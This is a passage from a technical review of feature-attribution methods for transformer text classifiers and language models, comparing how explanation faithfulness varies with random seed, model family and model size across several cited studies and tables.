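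The CamemBERT correlations come from only two texts and one attribution method, so they don't give a general estimate of how much explanations vary with the random seed. The method may account for some of the disagreement. Bogaert and colleagues claim only that anyone who explains such a model should find out how much the explanation varies, and their results justify that claim.

These studies measure whether copies highlight the same words, but comparing faithfulness also requires knowing how much the faithfulness score varies between copies. Suppose three copies of model A have normalised scores of 0.80, 0.72 and 0.64, and three copies of model B have 0.70, 0.62 and 0.54. Model A's average is 0.10 higher, but a tester with only one copy of each could find A ahead by as much as 0.26 or B ahead by as much as 0.06. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even between copies that differ only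 in their seed, because small differences in parameters can change the limits used to normalise the scores.

A prompted decoder has no fine-tuning seed to vary, and few organisations could repeat its pretraining. Prompt wording is a comparable source of arbitrary variation, as Basu and Chakraborty found with GPT-2. Testing several reasonable prompts for each model would give at least a rough noise floor.

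### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that some of this disagreement is unavoidable. They consider three properties of a ranking of features:

- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever that model's importance score for the first is higher.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every model the training procedure might produce.
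- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if two trained models score some pair of features in opposite orders. Suppose one copy of a classifier scores "brilliant" above "gripping" and another copy does the reverse. A complete ranking must put one of the words first, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both copies, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the copies.

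This proof is valid but nearly restates its assumption. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that it is deliberately simple, and they checked it in Lean, a program for verifying proofs. Their more substantial claim is that such reversals are inevitable when features are correlated. To show this, they assume that swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, that swapping them in any model gives another model of the same kind, and that a random training procedure treats them symmetrically. Under these assumptions, each feature ranks higher half the time. They admit that they argue only informally for one step, which rules out exact ties.

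Their best evidence comes from tabular data. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of cell nuclei with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. In a loan dataset, three pairs of correlated features never became unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Correlated features therefore become unstable only if they also matter about equally.

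The basic theorem applies to redundant words in a transformer classifier. If two copies of the classifier rank "brilliant" and "gripping" in opposite orders, no single complete ranking can be faithful to both. The stronger claim, that either order is equally likely, doesn't follow, because its assumptions don't hold here. The words differ in frequency, meaning and typical context, so swapping them would change the data. Every copy also starts from the same pretrained encoder, which already represents them differently. And words can be redundant in one review without being correlated across the dataset.

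Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a transformer, on SST-2 with five seeds and ranked neighbouring words by attention. They found the order unstable for 14.5% of the pairs, meaning it flipped more than 10% of the time. "Not" and "bad" flipped 40% of the time, though with five models this could mean that only one disagreed. They call the result suggestive and say it does not extend the theorem to transformers.

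Their remedy is to average the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and report a tie when two features are interchangeable. Twenty-five may be too few. For the most unstable pair of features in the breast-cancer data, the order still flipped 30% of the time when they averaged over 25 models. It never flipped with 50, but they had only 50 models in total, so every average probably used the same models.

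The average score across trained copies of a text classifier describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which can help a developer choose between two architectures. An auditor who must explain a decision by one deployed classifier needs that classifier's own scores, even if another copy would have ranked the words differently.

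## How results differ between model families

Studies that compare model families have measured whether the models' top-scored words match and whether a scoring method that is faithful on one model is also faithful on another. Only the second comparison can show that a method has failed, because two models can assign the same label by relying on different words.

### Different models, different top words

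In 2019, Lai and colleagues compared linear support vector machines (SVMs), XGBoost (a combination of many decision trees), an LSTM with attention (an older type of neural network that processes words in order) and BERT. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews and SST sentences, and to spot fake reviews. The researchers scored words with LIME, SHAP and a measure built into each model, such as the SVM's coefficients or BERT's attention weights.

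With every scoring method, the SVM and XGBoost shared more top words with each other than with the neural networks. For the restaurant review mentioned in the first section, the SVM and XGBoost share six of their top ten words when ranked by the built-in scores, an overlap of 6/14 or 0.43. The SVM and BERT share only "quick", an overlap of 1/19 or 0.05. With LIME, the two overlaps rise to 0.54 and 0.18.

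LIME generally made the models' top words more similar than the built-in scores did, probably because it depends only on the models' outputs. The built-in scores measure different things, coefficients for the SVM and attention weights for BERT, so some of the gap between the two models comes from the scoring methods. But LIME did not eliminate that gap. Two models' top words were also not always more similar when the models predicted the same label, and in fake-review detection they often weren't.

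The neural networks' top words also varied more across the dataset. Lai and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when the same few words keep ranking highest and high when many different words do. They interpret high entropy as a lack of consistency. High entropy isn't necessarily a fault, because a neural network, unlike a linear SVM, can weigh the same word differently in different reviews. But noisy scores would also raise the entropy, and the measure can't distinguish between the two causes.

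### Low agreement between language models

Agreement between large language models can be very low. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, score a word without access to the model's weights or probabilities. They replace the word with close synonyms, sample many answers to the original and changed prompts, and convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The word's score is

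2 × (average distance between original and changed answers) − (average distance among original answers) − (average distance among changed answers)

The two subtracted terms correct for variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. If the synonym makes no difference, the score should be close to zero.

Rauba and colleagues ranked the words of a prompt in this way for seven models and correlated the rankings. The 21 correlations averaged 0.15. The highest was 0.44, between Mistral-7B and MagicPrompt, a model for writing image-generation prompts. They describe GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as an example of higher agreement between similar architectures, but the two models had a correlation of only 0.14, while GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B had one of 0.38.

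Sampling noise could explain much of this disagreement. In one of the study's examples, a medical prompt, none of the five highest-scored words had a statistically significant effect on the answers. If most scores are mostly noise, even identical models will rank the words differently. For example, if repeating the measurement on one model gave a correlation of 0.3 with the first run, two models that relied on exactly the same words would also have a correlation of only about 0.3. Without such a repeat for each model, it is hard to tell how much the models themselves differ. The study also scores words by their effect on free-text answers, so its correlations may not carry over to classifiers.

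Even a noise-free disagreement would not show that either explanation is wrong. Suppose classifiers A and B both rate a film review positive with probability 0.94, and the top word is "superb" for A and "moving" for B. A tester can remove each word from both models' inputs:

| Word removed | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| "moving" | 0.91 | 0.58 |

In this case both attributions are right, and the classifiers depend on different words. If removing "superb" had left A's score at 0.93, A's attribution would be suspect, unless another word of praise made "superb" redundant.

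### A planted word in four model families

The Oxford master's thesis *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2022) tested whether scoring methods stay faithful when the model changes. It compared BERT, RoBERTa, the small version of GPT-2, and the encoder from T5, a Google encoder-decoder model. With these versions of GPT-2 and T5, each model had between 109 and 124 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

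In one test, the thesis randomised the labels of SST sentences, then added "positive" or "negative" to the end of each sentence to match its new label. For example, "the film was good" might receive the label negative and become "the film was good negative". A classifier can do well on this data only by using the last word.

The table shows how often each of seven methods ranked that word first, across 500 texts per model. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together, while average attention takes their mean.

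| Method | T5 | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Very good | Very good | Much weaker | Very good |
| LIME | Very good | Middling | Middling | Poor |
| KernelSHAP | Middling | Middling | Middling | Poor |
| Gradient | Slightly above random | Below random | Slightly above random | Below random |
| Gradient times input | Slightly above random | Slightly above random | Slightly above random | Slightly above random |
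| Average attention | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Attention rollout | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

No method did well on all four models. Validating LIME on T5 would not have shown that it was reliable on GPT-2, where it lost most of its ability to find the deciding word. Integrated gradients worked on both T5 and GPT-2 but not on RoBERTa.

The thesis also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency on e-SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar dataset that draws its sentences from ten genres, including fiction and telephone conversations. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP were again the best methods for the three encoders. BERT and RoBERTa differed by about 20% in comprehensiveness on MultiNLI. The scores were not normalised, so this gap may partly reflect how each model responds to masking. On e-SNLI, no method matched the human highlights more than about 40% of the time on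 any model.

The planted-word test always put the word at the end, which weakens all of these results. A useless method that always gave the last word the highest score would have passed perfectly, and one biased towards early words would have failed even if it also responded to the right evidence. Planting the word at random positions would separate position bias from response to the evidence.

### Why several methods failed on GPT-2

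With GPT-2, both attention methods ranked the planted word last in essentially every text because of the word's position. In a decoder such as GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can receive attention from every token in the text, while the last can receive it only from itself.

Averaging the attention that each token receives turns this restriction into a ranking by position. Suppose a text has ten tokens and each one divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. The first token receives all of its own attention, half of the second token's, a third of the third's and so on:

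first token: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.29

last token: (1/10) / 10 = 0.01

The first token scores 29 times as high as the last, although no token gives it special attention. GPT-2 predicts the label from the last token, so a better score would use only that token's attention, which can go to any word in the text. This would remove the distortion, but perhaps not all of the bias. *Explanation Bias is a Product* cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues that language models give their first tokens a lot of attention whatever those tokens mean. The thesis result is therefore evidence only against averaging attention in a decoder. Basu and Chakraborty's later win rates for attention also varied widely between decoders.

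LIME and KernelSHAP probably failed for a different reason. The thesis suggests that changing an early token has an outsized effect in GPT-2, because the representations of all later tokens depend on it. Another possible cause is that both methods replace words with special tokens, which are unfamiliar to GPT-2. The thesis did not test either explanation.

The unfamiliar tokens also made the removal tests unreliable for GPT-2. On the planted-word data, all the methods had about the same comprehensiveness and sufficiency as random scores. This could happen if, for example, GPT-2 gave any heavily masked text a probability of about 0.6. If the original probability was 0.95, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would both be about 0.35 for every ranking of the words, so the tests would measure the effect of masking on GPT-2 rather than the quality of the attribution. On MultiNLI and e-SNLI, some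 of the better methods did outperform the rest for GPT-2, but by less than for the encoders.

### Architecture, pretraining or size?

The other half of the thesis compared different sizes of one model family, using T5 encoders with about 11, 20, 35 and 110 million parameters, all pretrained on the same data. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP nearly always ranked the planted word first, except that LIME did somewhat worse on the smallest model. These methods also scored highest on MultiNLI and e-SNLI at every size, and their scores changed little as model size increased.

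Attention rollout seemed to be an exception, but counting only first places can exaggerate the difference between models. It always ranked the planted word first in the 20-million-parameter model and never did in the other three. The word's average rank stayed within about the top 10 to 20% of tokens in all four models, so it had often only dropped from first place to second.

The thesis concludes that model size had little effect on the quality of explanations and that architecture had a much larger effect. The conclusion about size is sound for these four models, but their sizes span only a tenfold range and the largest is no bigger than BERT-base. It may not hold for decoders with hundreds of times as many parameters.

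It is less certain that architecture causes these differences, because the four families also differ in pretraining data, pretraining task and tokeniser. BERT and RoBERTa have nearly identical architectures, yet integrated gradients found the planted word far less often in RoBERTa. The cause could be any of RoBERTa's larger vocabulary, its longer pretraining on more data, or its lack of BERT's second pretraining task, judging whether one sentence followed another.

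KernelSHAP also performed differently on two T5 models with the same basic design and about the same number of parameters. It nearly always found the planted word in the largest T5 from the size series, but on the T5 from the comparison of families, it did only about as well as on BERT and RoBERTa. Google had trained the second T5 on an additional mixture of supervised tasks. Something other than architecture or size must have caused the difference in results.

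The differences between model families could be due to the random seed alone. The thesis used only one fine-tuned model for each combination of model and dataset, and the previous section described how much attributions can vary between two copies of the same classifier. The thesis lists this as a limitation and proposes two better experiments: repeating the fine-tuning several times, and training models from scratch that differ in only one component.

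### Randomised layers, averaged scores and attacks

A scoring method that ignores what a model has learned cannot be faithful to that model. The thesis tests for this by replacing each model's trained parameters with random values, either in one block of layers at a time or cumulatively from the last block to the first, and correlating the new word rankings with the originals over 50 texts per model.

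The correlation fell to about zero after randomising one or two blocks for the gradient methods, but fell gradually for average attention in the encoders. In the larger encoders, attention rollout hardly changed until the randomisation reached the early layers, so its scores contained almost no information about the later layers. Neither attention method changed at all for GPT-2, as the calculation above would predict if the ranking depends mainly on word order.

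A method can pass this test by reacting strongly to a model's parameters and still point to the wrong words. The plain gradient passed on every model, but on some of them it was no better than random at finding the planted word. The thesis left LIME and KernelSHAP out of this test because they don't use the parameters directly.

Averaging several methods was more useful in practice, since it gives some protection when nobody knows which method suits a new model. The thesis scaled each method's scores to add up to one, then averaged them. An average of integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP found the planted word about as often as the best single method on all four models, including GPT-2, where two of the three did poorly. Adding the four weaker methods made the average much worse at ranking the planted word first on GPT-2. Neither average improved on the best single method in the removal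 tests.

Finally, the thesis reports attacks that altered the input vectors to lower the scores of the top-ranked tokens while keeping the predicted label the same. On the planted-word data, these attacks changed at least 40% of the top positions for every model and gradient method, and often 80 to 100%. The top positions changed slightly less with integrated gradients on two of the four models, but with only 16 texts per model the difference could be due to chance.

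The predicted label can stay the same while its probability falls from 99% to 51%, in which case a faithful explanation probably should change. A second version of the attack in the thesis therefore also penalised changes in probability. On MultiNLI, this version kept the probabilities much closer to the originals but changed the rankings almost as much as the first, so changes in the prediction don't fully explain the instability. The measure exaggerates the instability, though, because it counts two top words swapping places as two changes. The altered vectors also need not correspond to real words, so the results describe a worst case, not the effect of an ordinary typo.

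### Preferences for certain words and positions

Differences between families could also come from preferences unrelated to the task. *Explanation Bias is a Product*, by Kamp, Bakker and Blok, tests for this with texts that contain no evidence for either label. Each text has 20 tokens in random order and a random label. One dataset uses only "table", "the" and full stops, another uses only full stops and commas, and a third uses different punctuation marks that each appear once.

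Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, an updated encoder with 149 million parameters, ten times each on these datasets. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers then recorded which token each of six explanation methods scored highest in each test text. If a method has no preference, every position and every type of token should rank first equally often.

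They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *p* is the share of texts in which a position came top, *u* is the equal share it should have, and *m* is the average of the two, the distance is

JS = √[ ½ Σ p · log₂(p / m) + ½ Σ u · log₂(u / m) ]

The score is 0 when there is no preference and can approach 1 when the preference is very strong. With two types of token, a 70/30 split gives 0.17. With 20 positions, a method that chose the first position in three-quarters of the texts and spread its other choices evenly over the other positions would score 0.65.

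The table gives the average distances over the six methods, with BERT first and ModernBERT second.

| Content of the texts | Preference for positions | Preference for words or marks |
|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 0.29 |

The scores for BERT were more biased toward certain positions in the text than those for ModernBERT on two of the three datasets, while the scores for ModernBERT were more biased toward particular tokens on all three. Kamp and colleagues call this a trade-off, but comparing two models cannot show that reducing one bias increases the other.

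The scoring method mattered as much as the model. The plain gradient usually showed the strongest position bias, reaching 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where it mostly picked the first token. LIME scored only 0.07 on the same model and data, so the difference must come at least partly from the methods.

Kamp and colleagues also attribute the preferences to the scoring methods instead of the models, because the data contained nothing to learn. This doesn't follow, because the outputs of a classifier trained on random labels may still depend on the first token or on commas as a result of its pretraining or random starting values. In that case, an attribution that consistently highlights the first token could be faithful.

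They also found that the method that disagreed most with the others usually had the strongest preferences for particular positions, and they suggest that outlying explanations may be less reliable. This pattern is partly arithmetic, because if five methods choose positions nearly evenly and one does not, that one will be furthest both from an even spread and from the other five. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency could not show whether the outlying explanations were less reliable, since both were close to zero for every method, as expected when the classifier has learned nothing that removing a token could destroy.

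A second experiment used real sentences and two accurate classifiers, each with an F1 score above 0.98. The classifiers detected whether a text described a cause and its effect. Each text combined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal. The researchers included all six orders of each trio so that the sentence with the strongest evidence appeared equally often in first, second and third place.

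BERT's top-scored words came slightly too often from the last sentence, especially in texts without causes, and the preferences were generally weaker for ModernBERT. In one example, LIME's top words for BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while integrated gradients' top words for ModernBERT were a mixture of verbs, punctuation and topic words. Both the model and the method differ in this example, so it can't show which caused the difference.

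### How position encoding could cause this

BERT and ModernBERT represent word order differently. Kamp and colleagues suggest that this may explain why BERT showed stronger preferences for certain positions, but they did not test the idea.

BERT learns a separate vector for each position and adds it to the word's embedding. If *e* stands for a word vector and *p* for a position vector, the token at position i enters the model as eᵢ + pᵢ. In the first layer, the attention score between positions i and j (before scaling) is

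(W_Q (eᵢ + pᵢ)) · (W_K (eⱼ + pⱼ))

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Multiplying this out gives four terms, one of which is (W_Q pᵢ) · (W_K pⱼ). It contains no word vectors, so it stays the same whatever words are in the two positions. BERT can therefore learn to give position 20 extra attention regardless of its content.

Adding the word and position vectors also creates a problem for gradients. Because the model receives only the sum eᵢ + pᵢ, a tiny change to either vector has the same effect on the output, so their gradients are identical. If the output is sensitive to position 20, the plain gradient attributes that sensitivity to whichever word is there.

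ModernBERT uses rotary position embeddings instead of separate position vectors. The embeddings rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends on their content and the distance between them. Moving both tokens five places to the right leaves the score unchanged, so no position has a built-in advantage.

A model with rotary encoding can still determine a word's absolute position, because every input begins with the same special token and the word's distance from that token reveals where it is. This may explain why ModernBERT still showed a strong preference for the first position on one dataset. The two encoders also differ in size and pretraining data, so a convincing test would train two otherwise identical encoders with different position encodings and compare their attributions.

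### Too few models to find a cause

Claims that better models have better explanations call for similar caution. Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1 in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*. Their method, gSMILE, resembles LIME. It edits the prompt, measures how far the output shifts and fits a weighted linear model to the results. They report that Claude 2.1 had the highest fidelity, a measure of how well the linear model matches the language model, and that GPT-3.5 had the most consistent output.

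These results cover only three models, too few to establish whether attribution quality rises with a model's accuracy or any other property. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so an attribution measure unrelated to accuracy has a one-in-six chance of ranking them in the same order as accuracy does. Dehghani and colleagues use five measures. If these were independent of each other and unrelated to accuracy, the chance that at least one would match the accuracy ranking would be 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. A correlation between the values themselves would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant with three models.

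## How results change with model size

To separate the effect of size from that of architecture and training, researchers have to compare models from one family. In the Oxford thesis's comparison of four T5 encoders, size mattered little, but the largest model had only about 110 million parameters.

### LIME on four sizes of DeBERTaV3

Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, compared DeBERTaV3 encoders with 22, 44, 86 and 304 million parameters, fine-tuned on MNLI (the MultiNLI dataset from the previous section) and SNLI. They also tested the models, without further training, on CoS-e, a set of common-sense questions with five possible answers each.

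They explained 100 texts from each dataset with LIME and measured comprehensiveness by removing the top 10%, 30% and 50% of tokens. For e-SNLI and CoS-e, they also measured the overlap (intersection over union) between LIME's top words and the words people had highlighted.

| Dataset | Measure | 22M | 44M | 86M | 304M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Accuracy | 87.8% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 90.2% |
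| | Comprehensiveness | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.823 |
| e-SNLI | Accuracy | 92.0% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 93.2% |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.726 | 0.724 | 0.764 | 0.778 |
| | Human overlap | 0.282 | 0.259 | 0.254 | 0.256 |
| CoS-e | Accuracy | 33.1% | 33.6% | 35.9% | 37.8% |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| | Human overlap | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.235 | 0.230 |

The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets, which Heyen and colleagues take as a sign that LIME is more faithful on larger models. But averages over 100 texts are noisy. On MNLI, the largest model's average is 0.038 higher than the smallest model's, with standard errors of 0.027 and 0.022. If the two averages are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.022² + 0.027²), or 0.035, so the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. It is 1.6 standard errors on e-SNLI and 3.1 on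 CoS-e. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about two, so only the CoS-e result is clear.

The researchers appear to have used the same 100 texts for all four models. If so, a paired test would detect smaller differences, because subtracting the small model's score from the large model's score on each text cancels out differences between easy and hard texts. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two models' scores, but if it were 0.5, the gaps would be 1.5, 2.2 and 4.3 standard errors, and e-SNLI would pass the threshold too.

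The standard errors also reflect only variation from the choice of texts. There was only one fine-tuned model of each size for MNLI and e-SNLI, so another training seed could have given different results.

Even the clear gap on CoS-e may reflect the large model's higher confidence rather than a better ranking by LIME. The probability of a label can't fall by more than its starting value, and a model that gets only a third of the questions right is probably often unsure. Suppose the small model starts at 0.50 and the large one at 0.60, and removing the top words brings both down to 0.20. Comprehensiveness is then 0.30 for the small model and 0.40 for the large one, although LIME may have ranked the words equally well for both. Normalised AOPC would help to separate the two possibilities, but Heyen and colleagues report only raw scores and no random baseline.

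For MNLI sentence pairs that contradict each other, comprehensiveness rose with each increase in model size, from 0.810 to 0.939, a gap of 3.1 standard errors. Pairs with the other two labels showed no such trend. In e-SNLI, however, the score for contradictions fell from 0.805 to 0.759, so the pattern doesn't hold even for the same label on a similar task.

LIME also took 8 to 11 times as long on the largest model as on the smallest. On CoS-e, explaining 100 questions took about 35 minutes for the smallest model and more than four and a half hours for the largest.

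### What flat overlap with human highlights means

Heyen and colleagues argue that the larger models perform better, so their explanations should agree more with people about which words matter. They infer from the flat overlap scores that LIME's explanations are to some extent misaligned with the models' internal processes.

A model can become more accurate by relying on words that people would not mark, so higher accuracy does not guarantee that its explanations will agree more with theirs. In one e-SNLI pair, the first sentence is "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and the second is "A man is touching a truck". The correct label is that the second sentence follows from the first. A reader might mark "leans over" and "touching". If a larger model relies mostly on the repeated words "man" and "truck", a faithful explanation will highlight those and have no overlap with the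 reader's choice.

The gains in accuracy were also too small to affect the overlap much. On e-SNLI, the largest model was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the smallest, so it classified about one more text in every 100 correctly. Even if the overlap on that text rose from 0 to 1, the average would rise by only 0.01, less than its standard error of 0.017. A larger increase would require the largest model to use different words from the smallest on texts that the smallest already classified correctly.

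Heyen and colleagues acknowledge that the inference conflicts with their own comprehensiveness results, which suggested that LIME became more faithful. They question comprehensiveness as a measure. When neither sentence in a pair settles whether the other is true, the correct label is "neutral", and removing words will often leave another neutral pair. The probability of "neutral" then hardly falls, however good the explanation is.

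They also point out that highlighted words can't express relations between words. That is another reason the overlap might stay flat. If larger models do better mainly because they handle combinations like "not bad" better, a list with one score per word may not show the improvement.

A planted-word test at each size would be better evidence.

### Four sizes of BERT with five seeds each

For the University of West Bohemia master's thesis *Attribution Methods for Explaining Transformers*, Bartička (2023) trained five copies of each of seven models to account for the effect of random seeds. Four of the models were versions of BERT with 11 to 110 million parameters, which Bartička fine-tuned on SST.

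SST includes human sentiment ratings for every word. Bartička measured how often a method's top word was the one people rated most strongly in the direction of the sentence's label, and did the same for the top five words. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The table gives the percentage agreement for the top word, then for the top five.

| | 11M | 29M | 42M | 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
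| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | 42.3 / 54.0 | 39.4 / 51.4 | 40.7 / 49.8 | 40.3 / 47.3 |
| Integrated gradients, 100 steps | 41.4 / 51.8 | 38.0 / 50.0 | 38.7 / 45.6 | 29.0 / 44.3 |
| SmoothGrad times input, 100 samples | 43.6 / 53.3 | 43.9 / 51.8 | 42.2 / 48.5 | 36.2 / 46.8 |
| Random scores | 6.3 / 33.7 | 6.0 / 33.3 | 6.6 / 33.1 | 5.7 / 32.8 |
| Classifier accuracy | 86.5 | 90.8 | 91.7 | 93.9 |

Agreement on the top five words fell as the models grew, with all three methods. The gap between the smallest and largest models was about seven percentage points, while copies of the same model typically differed by about one. The most accurate classifier therefore had the least plausible explanations. However, agreement on the top word hardly changed with KernelSHAP.

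The models differ in more than size. Only the largest distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters, and the other three learned partly by imitating a larger model, a process called distillation. Bartička also evaluated each model only on sentences that it classified correctly with a probability of at least 0.6. The smallest model gets more sentences wrong, so its explanations probably came from easier sentences.

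The human ratings could even penalize a model that handles negation better. They give each word the same sentiment regardless of the sentence, and Bartička acknowledges that this ignores negation. For example, "bad" is rated negative even in "not bad", which is a positive phrase. A good explanation of a model that interprets the phrase correctly might give "bad" a positive score, which would count as disagreement with the human ratings.

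Overfitting is another possible cause. When Bartička trained the 110-million-parameter BERT for five passes over the data instead of one, top-word agreement fell from 34.0% to 24.2% for integrated gradients but only from 41.3% to 40.6% for KernelSHAP. The drop for integrated gradients is nearly as large as the gap between the smallest and largest models. The size comparison used three passes for every model. If the largest model overfitted most, some of the apparent effect of size on the gradient methods came from overfitting.

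The best settings also changed with size. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 improved integrated gradients' top-word agreement from 25.1% to 29.0% on the largest BERT but made almost no difference on the smaller ones. The best replacement token for KernelSHAP varied between sizes, with no clear pattern. Someone who copies the settings from a small model to a larger one could mistake the effect of a poor setting for an effect of size.

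The other three models classified Czech news articles by topic, but they come from different families, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size. Their parameter counts are also misleading. One has 107 million parameters and another 110 million, but the first has only six narrow layers because the embeddings for its multilingual vocabulary make up much of its total.

The Czech results show that an effect of text length can be mistaken for a difference between models. KernelSHAP was the best method for the top word on the 110-million-parameter English BERT, but one of the worst on a Czech BERT of the same size. The English sentences averaged 24 tokens and the Czech articles 292, so 500 samples covered a far smaller share of the word combinations that LIME-style methods sample from. For one of the other Czech models, increasing the samples from 100 to 2,000 raised the share of topic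 keywords that appeared among the top five words from 10.6% to 21.7%.

### From BERT-base to BERT-large

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) covers a wider range of sizes, from TinyBERT with 14.5 million parameters to a DeBERTa model that the researchers put at 1.5 billion. Three machine-learning experts ranked the important words in 100 IMDB reviews and 100 tweets, and the researchers compared these rankings with those of six explanation methods. The table shows the agreement on the IMDB reviews, where 1 is a perfect match. Grad-CAM is a gradient method first developed for images.

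| Method | TinyBERT | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLM-R large | DeBERTa-xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

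Mersha and colleagues conclude that LIME's agreement with people improves as models become more complex. But on both IMDB and tweets, agreement fell from TinyBERT to BERT-base before rising again. The models in the last two columns differ in family as well as size. XLM-R is multilingual, and DeBERTa has a different attention mechanism.

BERT-base and BERT-large offer the cleanest comparison because they share a design and a training recipe, and BERT-large has about three times as many parameters. On both datasets, agreement was higher on BERT-large for LIME, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods, and lower for relevance propagation and attention. If the only difference were that the larger model relied more on the words people consider important, agreement should have risen for every faithful method. Some of these changes must therefore come from how each method responds to the larger model.

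All six methods were also less stable on BERT-large than on BERT-base, measured by the average change in word scores after an edit to the text. Zhang and colleagues found that flip rates fell with size in their decoders, which suggests the opposite trend. The average-change measure is hard to interpret because it depends on the scale of the scores. Attention weights that add up to one over a 250-token review can't change by more than 0.008 per token on average, even if all the attention moves to different tokens. Attention had the best stability score on every model, at 0.0073 or lower, but this could be because its scores are small.

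A separate consistency measure tests whether two copies of a model that produce different explanations also have different attention weights. Explanations based on attention scored 0.9999 on every model, as expected, because the test then compares attention with itself.

The paper gives no standard errors, and at least one value appears to be wrong. The table lists a human agreement of 0.70 for LIME with BERT-base on IMDB, but the combined score, which averages the four measures, implies 0.81 if the other three values are right. With 0.81, the rise in human agreement from BERT-base to BERT-large would be 0.08 instead of 0.19.

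These studies found that agreement with humans stayed flat across model sizes for LIME on DeBERTaV3, fell with size on small BERTs, and rose or fell between BERT-base and BERT-large depending on the method. They used different tasks and different measures of agreement, and only Heyen and colleagues also ran a removal test, so there is no reliable rule about how size affects word scores.

### Asking the model which words mattered

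Studies of much larger models have mostly examined a different kind of explanation, in which the model itself explains in writing why it chose a label. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) tested such explanations from Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They also developed the test with masked fine-tuning described earlier.

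For film reviews, the procedure has three steps:

1. Ask the model for the sentiment, allowing "neutral" and "unknown" as answers, and keep only the reviews it classifies correctly.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, such that nobody could determine the sentiment without them.
3. Replace those words with a marker for redacted text and ask for the sentiment again in a new conversation.

The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review. The test uses a new conversation because the model might otherwise take its answer from what it wrote earlier.

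In general, the larger models passed more often. The 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Falcon did very poorly at listing important words. But the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 did well on only two of the four tasks, and film reviews wasn't one of them. Mistral did far better on film reviews than every other model, including that Llama 2, which is ten times its size, so size didn't make up for the differences between model families.

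The Falcon family also had an exception. When Madsen and colleagues asked the models to redact the important words themselves, the 40-billion-parameter version did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on one simple question-answering task.

The pass rate also depends on how readily a model answers "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" whenever a text contained a redaction marker would pass with any list of words, and one that always guessed would fail even with a perfect list. A model could also pass by listing most of the review. Redacting the same number of random words would show how much these behaviours affect the pass rate. Without this baseline, higher pass rates for larger models may partly reflect a greater tendency to answer "unknown" when words are missing.

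### Edits that change the model's own label

A model can also explain its label with a counterfactual, a small edit to the text that should change the label. For example, it might turn "dull and predictable" into "engaging and enjoyable". The edit counts as faithful if the model then labels the edited text differently.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and e-SNLI, using three kinds of prompt. They found that the share of faithful edits rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). The table shows the share of edits that changed the label, averaged over the three prompts.

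| Model | Film reviews | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 4% | 20% |
| Llama, 3B | 46% | 23% |
| Llama, 8B | 90% | 63% |
| Llama, 70B | 89% | 88% |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 12% | 51% |
| Qwen, 3B | 26% | 64% |
| Qwen, 7B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen, 14B | 80% | 87% |
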